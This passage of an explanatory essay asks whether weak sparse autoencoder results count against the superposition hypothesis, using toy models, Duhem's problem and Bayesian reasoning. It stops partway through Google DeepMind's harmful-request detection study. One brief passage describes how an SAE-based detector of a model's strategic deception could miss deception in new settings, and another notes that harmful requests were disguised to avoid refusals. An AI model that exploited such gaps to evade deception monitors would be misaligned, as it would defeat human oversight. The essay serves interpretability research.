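# Does the Poor Performance of Sparse Autoencoders Count Against the Superposition Hypothesis?

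## Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

The superposition hypothesis holds that a neural network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions, and that it can do so because few of those properties are present at once. Researchers built the sparse autoencoder on this hypothesis. It approximates each internal state of a trained network as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list, and researchers hope that these entries match the properties the network represents. Since 2025, sparse autoencoders have often performed worse than simpler methods on practical tasks, which raises the question of whether the fault lies with the hypothesis or only with the tool.

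Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activation vector, $h$. The length of the list, $m$, is the number of dimensions, and each position in the list is a neuron. A language model produces one activation vector at every layer for every token (a word or a piece of one).

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". Defining the term more tightly has proved hard. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three definitions and leaned, without much attachment, towards the properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They committed themselves more firmly on how a network stores features: each feature $i$ has a direction $w_i$ in the space of activations and a strength $f_i$ on the current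 input, and the activation is the sum

$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d.$$

The strengths can be any function of the input, but the activation must be a linear function of the strengths. The best-known support for this linear picture comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language systems assign to words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Another argument, from architecture, is that a neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a direction in one step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the linear picture as an approximation that holds in some settings and has known counterexamples.

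If every feature lay along its own neuron, one could interpret a network neuron by neuron. Some neurons can be interpreted this way, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Superposition is one explanation for such neurons. If a network represents more features than it has neurons, some features have to share neurons.

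This sharing is possible because, although a space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $m$. Features whose directions are not exactly perpendicular interfere with each other, meaning that measuring an activation along one feature's direction also picks up a little of the other active features that overlap with it. When features are sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs, few of them are active together and the interference stays small. A nonlinear step, usually the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can then remove much of what remains.

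Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense features kept only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

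### Two features in one dimension

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the smallest case, which is one-dimensional, in full. The example stores two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, in the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. Their directions are $+1$ and $-1$ on the same axis. A ReLU decoder returns $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ for the first feature and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ for the second. With $p = 0.05$, the four possible inputs give the following results.

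| $f_1, f_2$ | Probability | $h$ | Decoder returns | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.9025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.0475 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.0475 | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

The decoder fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and leave the same $h$ as an empty input. That happens with probability $p^2$ and costs an error of 1 on each feature, so the expected error is $2p^2$, or 0.005. A network that refuses to share would store $f_1$ exactly and always answer 0 for $f_2$. It errs whenever $f_2$ is present, at an expected cost of $p$, or 0.05. Sharing is ten times better here, and it stays better for any $p$ below one half. (A slightly smarter rival answers with the average, $p$, for the feature it dropped. That lowers its error to $p(1-p) = 0.0475$ and moves the break-even point to one third.)

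The ReLU is essential to this result. $R^2$, a common measure of how well a readout recovers a feature, is the share of the feature's variance that the readout accounts for. The ReLU decoder reaches $1 - p/(1-p)$, about 0.95 at $p = 0.05$, and approaches 1 as the features become rarer. The best linear decoder gets $R^2 = 1/2$ at every $p$. Each feature contributes half of the variance of $h$, and a straight line cannot separate the two contributions. If the line rises between $h = 0$ and $h = 1$, as it must to detect $f_1$, it falls by the same amount between $h = 0$ and $h = -1$, although $f_1$ is absent at both of those points. Half of each feature's variance is left unexplained, for a total error of $p(1-p)$, the same as the smarter rival has without sharing. So the shared code has no advantage under a linear readout. This fits what Elhage and colleagues found for linear models generally,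 that representing more features than dimensions never helps.

The linear case matters because the linear probe is the standard simple tool for finding a property in a network. A researcher collects activations, labels each one by whether the input has the property, and fits a linear classifier to predict the label. In the one-dimensional code, a linear probe does poorly on a feature that can be recovered almost perfectly with a ReLU, so a low probe score doesn't necessarily mean the feature is absent.

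The ceiling of one half does not apply to wide layers, though. Shi and colleagues review a theorem on how wide a layer must be for one linear map to recover every feature to a fixed accuracy. The required width grows roughly with the square of the number of features active at once, but only with the logarithm of the total number of features. A linear probe can therefore read features from a wide layer that holds far more features than dimensions, as long as few are active at once, so a successful probe is not evidence against superposition.

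Shi and colleagues also adopt a precise definition of superposition. A set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with that of another in the set and a single decoder recovers all of their values to within a stated tolerance. The second condition is needed because directions can overlap too much for any decoder to recover the values. The definition doesn't specify how many features there are, so they add a measure, the number of recoverable features per dimension. The one-dimensional code scores 2 with a ReLU decoder. The hypothesis is that trained networks score above 1.

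### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemantic neurons drew researchers to superposition in the first place, but they are weak evidence for it. Take two features again and give them two neurons, one each. Now rotate the whole arrangement by 45 degrees. The neurons become

$$n_1 = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad n_2 = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Both neurons respond to both features, so anyone inspecting them one at a time would call them polysemantic. But the two feature directions are still perpendicular, and rotating back recovers both values exactly on every input, including the one where both features are present. The first neuron is the shared code from the last example, rescaled, and the second supplies the sum that was missing. There are two features in two dimensions and no superposition. The same can happen at any width. For example, a typical rotation of a thousand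 perpendicular features in a thousand dimensions makes every neuron respond slightly to every feature.

Some parts of a real network do nothing to prevent such a rotation. The residual stream of a transformer, the running sum that each block reads from and adds to, has no operation that singles out individual coordinates, so features may lie at any angle to them. Inside a layer that applies a ReLU to each neuron separately, features are more likely to line up with neurons. Even there, features can be mixed for reasons other than superposition. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own. In such networks, random starting weights can still put several features on one neuron, and some common forms of regularisation then keep them there.

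Bricken and colleagues found another cause of polysemanticity when they tried to train networks without superposition, even allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. The neurons stayed polysemantic. They explain this with an example of one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two, the network always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The polysemantic neuron has the lower loss, so training favours it.

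Finding units that are more interpretable than single neurons shows that neurons are the wrong units, but not that there are more features than dimensions. In the rotated code, a change of axes would improve on the neurons just as much, with exactly as many directions as dimensions. Barez and colleagues note that dictionary methods can return interpretable directions where there is no superposition, and they still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

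### From toy models to sparse autoencoders

Researchers know the feature directions $w_i$ in an artificial example, but not in a trained network. To get around this, Elhage and colleagues suggested training networks that have no superposition, searching for the feature directions in an ordinary network after training, or combining the two. Searching means finding an overcomplete dictionary, a set of more directions than there are dimensions, in which each activation is a weighted sum of only a few entries. Neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers had studied this problem for decades as sparse coding. Elhage and colleagues worried about its scale, since a large language model would require factoring a matrix of millions of neurons by billions of tokens.

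Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* used a surprisingly simple method to recover known features from artificial activations made from them. The method trains a one-layer autoencoder, a small network that learns to reproduce its own input, with a penalty on hidden activity. A follow-up, *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, reproduced the result on artificial data. It also noted that the original method had struggled on real models, though a later update showed promise on extremely small ones. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic got the method to work on language models, as did Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

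A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list of coefficients $z$, most of them zero, and the decoder adds up dictionary directions in those proportions to give a reconstruction $\hat h$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Uh + b), \qquad \hat h = Dz + c.$$

The columns of $D$ are the dictionary, and training learns them together with the encoder weights $U$ and the offsets $b$ and $c$. Each entry of the dictionary, with its coefficient, is a latent. The neutral word is useful because whether a latent matches a feature of the network is exactly what is in doubt. (The names can confuse here. The network has already encoded its features in $h$, so the SAE's *encoder* does the job that the ReLU *decoder* did in the one-dimensional example.)

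In the original design, training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|,$$

a reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty whose weight $\lambda$ the researcher chooses. No labels enter, and neither does anything about what the network later does with $h$.

The one-dimensional code shows that an SAE can reconstruct an activation perfectly and still miss the features in it. An SAE with two latents, pointing along $+1$ and $-1$, can reconstruct $h = f_1 - f_2$ perfectly with at most one latent active. When both features are present, $h$ is zero, and the SAE reconstructs it with no latent active, missing both features. The sparsity penalty also makes the SAE understate features that are present, an effect called shrinkage. When $h = 1$, for example, the loss is lowest when the coefficient is $1 - \lambda/2$ rather than 1.

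Researchers would ideally limit L0, the average number of latents active on an input. Counting active latents gives training no useful gradient, because a small change in a coefficient almost never changes the count, so the first SAEs penalised the sum of the coefficients instead. Later designs control the count more directly. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest coefficients on each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and zeroes any coefficient below it.

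The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents and studied one of 4,096 in detail. Later work used up to 34 million latents for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, about 12 million of which ever became active. None of these numbers is a count of the features in a network. As Shi and colleagues note, the makers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, warned that 30 million latents would not mean there were 30 million features, since many probably overlap.

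Bricken and colleagues tried several stronger sparse coding algorithms but settled on the SAE, partly because it could handle 8 billion activation vectors. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might extract features that the network itself cannot access. An SAE encoder is a linear map followed by a ReLU, which is about what a network layer can compute.

In early work by Bricken and colleagues, one latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98% of those on which its activation is high. No single neuron does this; the one whose activity tracks the latent most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Switching the latent off made the network worse at predicting Arabic text. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model write a description of each latent and then scored how well the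 description predicted the latent's activity on new text. On average, their latents scored higher than neurons, random directions and two classical decompositions, but the margin shrank in deeper layers. By layer 4 of the model they tested, the SAE scored about the same as independent component analysis, which returns no more directions than there are dimensions. Both studies made a strong case against single neurons as the unit of analysis, but by the rotation argument this leaves open how many features there are.

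### Three claims that can come apart

The abstract of Cunningham and colleagues presents their results as a sign that superposition in language models can be resolved. A statement like that runs together three claims:

- The network uses superposition: it represents more features than it has dimensions.
- Its features are single sparse directions, each with one strength that is zero on most inputs.
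- Training an SAE on the network's activations finds those directions.

The network could use superposition even if many of its features were not single directions. Shi and colleagues discuss language models that represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which requires a plane rather than a line, though they add that the circle might arise from several one-dimensional features squeezed together. Planes and curves can overlap just as lines can, and a model with many of them might still have too few dimensions to keep them separate. A dictionary of single directions would split each circle across several entries.

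The features could also be single sparse directions without superposition, if there were no more features than dimensions. An SAE with a dictionary eight times as wide as the layer would still train and return thousands of latents, because its objective doesn't test whether the extra width corresponds to anything in the network.

Both claims about the network could be true even if the SAE misses the network's features. Cunningham and colleagues assume that each activation is a sparse sum of unknown feature directions, but this does not guarantee that a given training objective will find those directions. Different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, and the sparsity penalty is sometimes lower for a wrong one. If "red" and "triangle" often occur together, for example, an SAE can represent the pair with one active latent for "red triangle" instead of two separate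 ones. Shi and colleagues review mathematical analyses in which even the best solution of an SAE's objective recovers the true features only under narrow conditions on sparsity. Training may also fail to reach that solution.

A poor result on a practical task is evidence about all three claims together, and it also depends on whether the task needed the network's own features.

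## What the failure of a tool says about the theory behind it

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) states the expectation behind most work with sparse autoencoders: if networks use superposition, SAEs should recover the features. Anyone who takes poor SAE results as evidence against superposition runs this inference backwards. Written out in full, the path from the hypothesis to a good benchmark score has at least six links:

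1. The network represents more features than it has dimensions.
2. Its features are single directions, each active on few inputs.
3. Those directions minimise the SAE's training objective.
4. Training reaches that minimum, or comes close to it.
5. The encoder reads the right coefficients off a new activation.
6. The task depends on the features that the SAE has found.

Links 3, 4 and 5 split up the claim that an SAE finds the network's features, and each can break for its own reason.

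Link 3 can fail even in a simple case. Suppose a network has a direction $w_1$ for "begins with S" and a perpendicular direction $w_2$ for "is the word *short*", both of length 1. The second feature is present only when the first is. An SAE with exactly these two directions in its dictionary must activate both latents on *short*, each with a coefficient of 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2. If we replace the second direction with $(w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt{2}$, halfway between the two, and leave the first latent inactive on *short*, a single latent with a coefficient of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ gives the same reconstruction at a lower penalty. Nothing changes for other words that begin with S. The training loss is therefore lower for a dictionary whose "begins with S" latent does not activate on *short*, even though the word begins with S.

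This is a variant of a construction by Chanin and colleagues, who call the effect absorption. Shi and colleagues review the construction and caution that it does not identify the best dictionary overall. But link 3 fails if any dictionary is better than the network's own directions. Chanin and colleagues also found a latent in an SAE for Gemma 2 that activates on words beginning with S but does not activate on *short*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) mentions a more extreme case, in which two features always occur together in the data and no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

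Link 5 can fail even when the dictionary is perfect, because the encoder is so simple. A sparse optimisation algorithm, which searches for the best combination of dictionary entries, can extract more from the same activation. According to the theory that Shi and colleagues review, the width such an algorithm needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features, whereas the width a linear map needs grows with the square of that number. An SAE's encoder falls somewhere between the two because it applies a ReLU after a linear map.

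Shi and colleagues add that a feature may develop across several layers, in which case a dictionary trained on one layer captures only part of it.

### Duhem's problem

At the start of the twentieth century, the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that a physicist never derives a prediction from one hypothesis alone. The derivation also uses other theories, including theories about how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the other theories is wrong, but the physicist can't tell from the experiment which one.

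Duhem's best-known example concerns the nature of light. Newton held that light consists of tiny projectiles, and his system implied that light travels faster in water than in air. In the nineteenth century Foucault measured the two speeds and found the reverse. Many physicists concluded that light is not made of projectiles. Duhem objected that the prediction also relied on assumptions about how water and air act on the projectiles, and that physicists who cared enough could have changed those assumptions and kept the projectile hypothesis. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient from the symptoms of the whole body, rather than a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and inspect each wheel.

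Duhem also objected that even if Foucault's result had ruled out the theory that light consists of projectiles, it would not have proved that light is a wave in a medium, since nobody could be sure that these were the only two options. Maxwell later offered a third, that light is a periodic electrical disturbance. Any list of explanations for the failures of SAEs may be incomplete in the same way, so ruling out all but one would not prove the one that remains.

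Scientists can still have better reasons to blame one assumption than another. Dietrich and Honenberger (2020), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, distinguish a logical form of the problem, in which the failed prediction is all anyone knows, from an epistemic form, in which scientists have other information that can justify suspecting one assumption more than the rest. Scientists routinely solve the epistemic form. Mayo, in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, argues that they do so by testing the auxiliary assumptions separately from the main hypothesis. Interpretability researchers can sometimes work like the watchmaker by generating artificial activations for which links 1 and 2 hold by construction, as Korznikov and colleagues (2026) did in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, and seeing whether the tool still fails.

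### Five accounts of the same failure

Each way of breaking the chain gives a different account of why an SAE might do badly.

| Account | What went wrong | More features than dimensions? |
|---|---|---|
| Task-mismatch | The dictionary is sound, but the task asks for something else (link 6) | Yes |
| Optimizer | The objective is right, but training does not reach the best dictionary (link 4) | Yes |
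| Objective | The best solution of the objective is not the network's own set of features (link 3) | Yes |
| Structured-feature | Important features are multi-dimensional, curved or dense, so single sparse directions break them up (link 2) | Possibly |
| No-surplus | There are no more features than dimensions, or no privileged set of features at all (link 1) | No |

Only the no-surplus account implies that there is no superposition. Under the structured-feature account, superposition may or may not occur, because planes and curves can share dimensions too. The table has no row for a faulty encoder (link 5). It fits best with the optimizer account, since in both cases the trained SAE falls short of what its objective and dictionary size allow.

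The accounts can also all be true at once. A network might have both circular and ordinary features, an SAE might absorb some of the ordinary ones, and the task used to test it might need neither kind. Shi and colleagues examine the documented failures of SAEs assumption by assumption and conclude that curved and dense representations limit what a sparse dictionary can recover but don't refute superposition. They are right, but a failure can make a hypothesis less likely without refuting it.

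In *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, StefanHex gives a more fundamental argument for the objective account than absorption. Training an SAE is a compression problem. In the toy models of superposition, the network was also trained only to compress its features, so it is natural that an SAE finds the directions the network uses. A language model, however, is trained to predict text. That requires storing and using information, but the directions that best compress its activations on some dataset need not be the ones it computes with.

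StefanHex illustrates this with a language model whose training text excluded Wikipedia. An SAE trained on that model's activations over text that includes Wikipedia will probably learn latents for Wikipedia's citation syntax or its neutral style, because such latents help compress those activations. These latents would describe the dataset rather than the model, since nothing in the model's training would have led it to set aside a direction for either.

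In a second example, a model plays strategy games, and an SAE finds a latent that is active during strategic deception. Suppose the model has no feature for strategic deception, and its deception comes from a broader feature for power dynamics, which happened to produce one cluster of activations in those games. A deception detector based on the latent would miss deception that arises from the broader feature in other settings. On a benchmark, the detector would appear to work on familiar data and fail on new data.

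Both examples are hypothetical, and StefanHex concedes that the model probably uses concepts that are common in the training data. StefanHex also thinks superposition is likely, so the post argues against trusting SAEs while accepting the theory they rest on. StefanHex proposes testing whether anyone can, without consulting the dataset, tell five real latents from five made-up ones with similar properties. In the toy models this is easy, because the weights visibly line up with the feature directions. If nobody could do it for a language model's latents, that would support the objective account, but it would also support the version of the no-surplus account on which there is no privileged set of features to find.

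### How far a failure moves the odds

Bayes' rule turns Duhem's point into a question of degree. Let $S$ be the claim that the network uses superposition and $F$ the event that an SAE fails a test. Then

$$\frac{P(S \mid F)}{P(\text{not } S \mid F)} = \frac{P(F \mid S)}{P(F \mid \text{not } S)} \times \frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not } S)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, and it contains all the evidence the test provides. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

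Suppose the odds for superposition start at 4:1, a probability of 0.80. If superposition holds, the other five links still have to hold too. If each does so independently with a probability a little under 0.8, all five hold about 30% of the time, so we can assume that the SAE fails with probability 0.7. If superposition doesn't hold, we can set the probability of failure at 0.9 rather than 1, because an SAE can return useful directions where there is no superposition. One failure then multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.9, which brings them to 3.1:1 and lowers the probability of superposition only slightly, to 0.76. The same failure lowers the probability that superposition holds *and* the rest of the chain is intact from 0.24 to zero.

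*Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982) describes a similar case from nineteenth-century astronomy. The moon was slowly speeding up in its orbit, and Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for this. Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, and once it was corrected, theory and observation disagreed. Astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the auxiliary assumption that effects such as tidal friction were too small to matter. Dorling gives the theory a starting probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary 0.6, and assumes that only 2% of the probability assigned to rival theories belongs to rivals that could produce such an effect. The theory then drops from 0.9 to 0.897 and the auxiliary from 0.6 to about 0.003. If the starting values are swapped, the auxiliary still drops much further, from 0.9 to 0.067, while the theory drops from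 0.6 to 0.56. The theory loses little in either case because nearly all the probability assigned to its rivals belongs to ones that couldn't account for the moon's motion either.

How much an SAE's failure counts against superposition depends heavily on how strongly the no-surplus account predicts that failure. The account's two versions give different predictions. In one, the network has no privileged set of features, so an SAE has nothing to find and is almost certain to fail. In the other, the network has sparse features on perpendicular axes that are rotated away from the neurons. An SAE should find these more easily than overlapping features, because they don't interfere with each other. The figure of 0.9 is an average over both versions. Someone who puts most weight on the rotated version might use 0.7 instead, in which case a failure leaves the odds at 4:1.

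The 0.7 probability that SAEs would fail even if superposition were true is just as open to dispute. It suits someone who always doubted the tool. Many researchers in 2023 expected SAEs to work if superposition was true, so they should have put the probability of failure at something like 0.3. For them, one failure lowers the odds on superposition from 4:1 to 1.3:1. It would be too convenient for them to decide after seeing the results that they had never expected SAEs to work.

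Sober (2004), in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, objects to this style of argument because subjective probabilities give nobody else a reason to agree. He prefers likelihoods that come from data. In his example, a patient tests positive for tuberculosis with a kit from one of two companies, and the doctor doesn't know which. With one company's kit, a positive result is about 500 times as probable if the patient is ill as if the patient is not, and with the other's it is about 200 times as probable. The result therefore favours illness whichever kit the doctor used. Whether it favours one kit over the other depends on whether the patient is ill, and even then the largest ratio is 5 to 2. So a single result can be strong evidence about the hypothesis and almost no evidence about the auxiliary. Sober takes this to refute the view that evidence must affect both alike.

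Each company could estimate those likelihoods because it had tried its kit on 2,000 people whose condition it already knew. For SAEs, the closest equivalent is artificial data with known features. Nobody has one set of language models known to use superposition and another known not to, so for real models the likelihoods remain judgments.

### Repeated failures

Failures of the same kind of dictionary on five benchmarks are not independent, so they count less against superposition than five independent failures would. If each failure had a probability of 0.7 if superposition holds and 0.9 if it doesn't, five independent failures would bring the odds from 4:1 to about 1.1:1. Suppose instead that a family of dictionaries is sometimes bad enough to fail every test, with probability 0.4 if superposition holds and 0.8 if it doesn't, and otherwise fails each test half of the time. A single failure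 still has probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9, but five failures have probabilities of about 0.42 and 0.81, which leaves the odds at 2.1:1. Further tests of the same family can never push the odds below 2:1, because at most they can show that this family is bad. To learn more about superposition, researchers would have to test a different family.

This affects how to count the evidence since 2025. Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind reported that linear probes detected harmful requests better than SAE latents did, and others then reported similar losses for SAEs on other tasks. The later losses added less evidence than the first if they used similar dictionaries, because SAEs that differ only in how they enforce sparsity share links 2 and 3 almost entirely.

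Repeated failures could still reasonably count against superposition. If superposition is true and matters for how networks compute, tools built on it should eventually work. Researchers have been improving these tools with new objectives, better training and larger dictionaries. Each improvement removes a possible reason for failure other than the theory being wrong, so the probability of failure given superposition should fall over time, and each new failure should count for more. Even at the original 0.7 against 0.9, ten failures by truly independent tools would turn odds of 4:1 in favour of superposition into about 3:1 against.

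Logic alone never forces a scientist to give up a hypothesis, but Duhem thought it unreasonable to keep repairing a failing theory when a simpler and sounder one could replace it. For years the physicist Biot defended the theory that light consists of projectiles by adding corrections and extra hypotheses, and he gave it up after Foucault's experiment. Duhem thought Biot could have continued without contradicting himself, but that doing so would have shown a lack of good sense.

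Good sense is a weak criterion, and the same way of saving a theory can succeed in one case and fail in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the two standard examples. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and assumed an unknown planet, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, they assumed another planet, Vulcan, but it doesn't exist, and general relativity later explained Mercury's motion.

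The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a more usable standard. A research programme is healthy when its added assumptions predict new facts, some of which turn out to be true, and it degenerates when they only explain away known failures. Astronomers who assumed an unseen planet could predict where to look for it, and they found Neptune. Vulcan was a respectable proposal because it could be tested in the same way, but the search for it failed. By this standard absorption is a good defence of superposition, because researchers can use it to predict which words a latent should miss and then check. The claim that a task must not have needed the network's features is a poor defence unless somebody says in advance which tasks do.

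### The missing parallax

The search for stellar parallax shows how long such a dispute can last and what can end it. If the Earth circles the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift back and forth each year against more distant ones. *Seeing Earth's Orbit in the Stars* (Timberlake, 2012) recounts the search for this shift, which nobody could see in Copernicus's time. Copernicus replied that the stars were too far away for the shift to be visible, an auxiliary assumption with no independent support.

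It also created a problem about the size of stars. Stars look like small disks, and an object that appears a given size must be larger the farther away it is. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe calculated that in Copernicus's system even the smallest star would be far larger than the Sun (Graney 2011). Some Copernicans replied that an infinite God could easily make stars that large.

The telescope at first strengthened the case against a moving Earth. Graney's *The Accuracy of Galileo's Observations and the Early Search for Stellar Parallax* reports that Galileo measured the double star Mizar and found that the brighter component looked 1/300 as wide as the Sun. Assuming that stars are suns, he put it 300 times as far away as the Sun. The same reasoning puts the fainter component 450 times as far away. At those distances, the gap between the two, which he measured at 15 arcseconds, should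 change by several arcminutes over a year as the Earth moves, but it does not visibly change. Graney argues that, given what Galileo could have known, this was solid evidence against the Earth's motion.

The mistaken assumption was about the telescope. The disks Galileo saw came from diffraction and the limits of the eye, and had nothing to do with the size of the stars. If the Earth moved, failing to detect parallax seemed very improbable, but it was almost certain with the telescopes of the time.

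An apparent success could also mislead. In 1674 Robert Hooke announced he had detected parallax, based on four observations with an unreliable telescope. His contemporaries were not convinced, and later measurements showed they were right to doubt him.

The first good evidence of the Earth's motion came from a different effect. From 1725 James Bradley, at first with Samuel Molyneux, tracked the same star as Hooke and found a yearly motion of about 20 arcseconds, but three months out of step with what parallax would produce. He eventually explained it by the Earth's speed. Because the telescope moves while light travels down the tube, the observer has to tilt it slightly towards the direction of motion, and that direction changes over the year. This effect, the aberration of starlight, does not depend on how far away the stars are, so it tested the Earth's motion without the assumption about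 distance that had been in dispute since Copernicus.

Bradley's measurements also showed that any parallax of this star was probably under half an arcsecond, which put the star more than 400,000 times as far away as the Sun. Copernicus's excuse, that the stars were too far away to show a parallax, now included a minimum distance, and astronomers knew roughly how precise their instruments had to be. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel finally measured a parallax, for the star 61 Cygni. Carnegie Science gives the distance he obtained as 11.4 light years, which corresponds to a parallax of about 0.3 arcseconds.

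The parallel with SAEs is inexact in a way that favours superposition. If the Earth moves, parallax must exist, however small, whereas superposition could be true even if no SAE of any size recovered the features. A failed SAE is therefore a less direct test of superposition than a missing parallax was of the Earth's motion. The parallel does suggest looking for an effect of superposition that can be detected without SAEs, just as aberration revealed the Earth's motion regardless of how far away the stars were.

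### Useful tools and discriminating outcomes

Even if an SAE's failure is weak evidence against superposition, its success could be strong evidence for it, provided SAEs rarely succeed without superposition. In the first set of numbers, an SAE succeeds with probability 0.3 if superposition holds and 0.1 if it doesn't, so one success triples the odds of superposition from 4:1 to 12:1. But the 0.1 is doubtful, because an SAE can be useful when its latents compress the data well or follow rotated axes, and neither requires more features than dimensions. More generally, a false theory can lead to a success, as when astronomers used Newton's theory to find Neptune. If the chance of success without superposition were 0.25, one success would raise the odds only to 4.8:1.

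Duhem distinguished experiments of testing from experiments of application. In an experiment of testing, a physicist doubts a proposition and sets up conditions in which it could fail. In an experiment of application, the physicist takes theory for granted and uses it to get something done, such as measuring a battery's voltage in order to light a bulb. Most practical benchmarks for SAEs are closer to application. Their designers wanted to know whether SAEs help to detect or change something in a model, so they had no need to choose tasks on which superposition and its rivals predict different scores.

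An outcome is evidence for one account over another only if it is more likely under that account, and how much more likely matters more than how impressive the outcome looks. All five accounts make it fairly likely that an SAE will lose to a linear probe on a practical task, so such a loss is weak evidence for any one of them over the others. A failure on artificial data with known sparse directions is more informative, because it is likely under the optimizer and objective accounts, but the task-mismatch account gives no reason to expect it. But it doesn't help us decide between superposition and the no-surplus account, because whoever made the data chose how many features to include.

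## Tests on practical tasks against simpler methods

Researchers have tested SAEs on two kinds of practical task. Detection means telling from a model's activations whether the input has some property. Steering means changing the activations so that the model's output takes on some property. Most competing methods learn a direction or a classifier from labelled examples. An SAE learns its dictionary without labels, and the researcher then has to find one or a few suitable latents in it.

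### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAEs with linear probes at detecting harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They tested generalisation to unfamiliar data because SAEs should have an advantage there. A linear probe can use every dimension of the activation, so it may pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. A k-sparse probe is less able to do that because it can use only k SAE latents. If the latents match the model's own concepts, a k-sparse probe should be able to use the few relevant ones and still work on unfamiliar data.

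The harmful training requests came from HarmBench, a collection for testing whether models refuse, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The team disguised some harmful requests with text meant to keep a model from refusing them. They also made some alarming requests harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contains. They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with new disguises and new harmless tasks.

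The measure was AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the new data. No single latent from the original SAEs could fit the training data. A probe using about 20 latents could, and it also did well on fresh examples of the same kind. On the new kinds of prompt it did distinctly worse than the linear probe, though the team had predicted it would do better.

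The linear probe was so close to perfect that an SAE probe could at best have matched it, so it is unsurprising that the SAE probes did worse. They did well on familiar data but generalised worse than the linear probe, which is more informative because they were expected to generalise well.

One possible reason for the SAEs' poor performance was their training data. Google had trained them on the chat model's activations on ordinary text, not conversations. Smith and colleagues fine-tuned the SAEs on chat data, which closed about half of the gap to the linear probe, and in some cases the best single latent came close to the probe. Training new SAEs from scratch on chat data worked about as well. This fits StefanHex's point that an SAE's latents depend on the dataset as well as on the network. But adding the harmful-request prompts themselves to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference.

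The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat h$ instead of on the activation $h$. This removes the choice of latents from the comparison, since the probe can use any direction in $\hat h$. On familiar data, AUROC was only about 0.002 lower than with $h$. On the new data it was 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower after fine-tuning. With the 0.048 drop, the probe puts about one pair of prompts in 20 in the wrong order, compared with about one in 1,000 for a probe on $h$. The SAE therefore seems to discard some of the information that the linear probe uses on unfamiliar prompts. The task-mismatch account doesn't predict this by itself, because a sound dictionary should reconstruct activations well whatever the task. The other four accounts are all consistent with it.

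Smith and colleagues offer four explanations for the failure:

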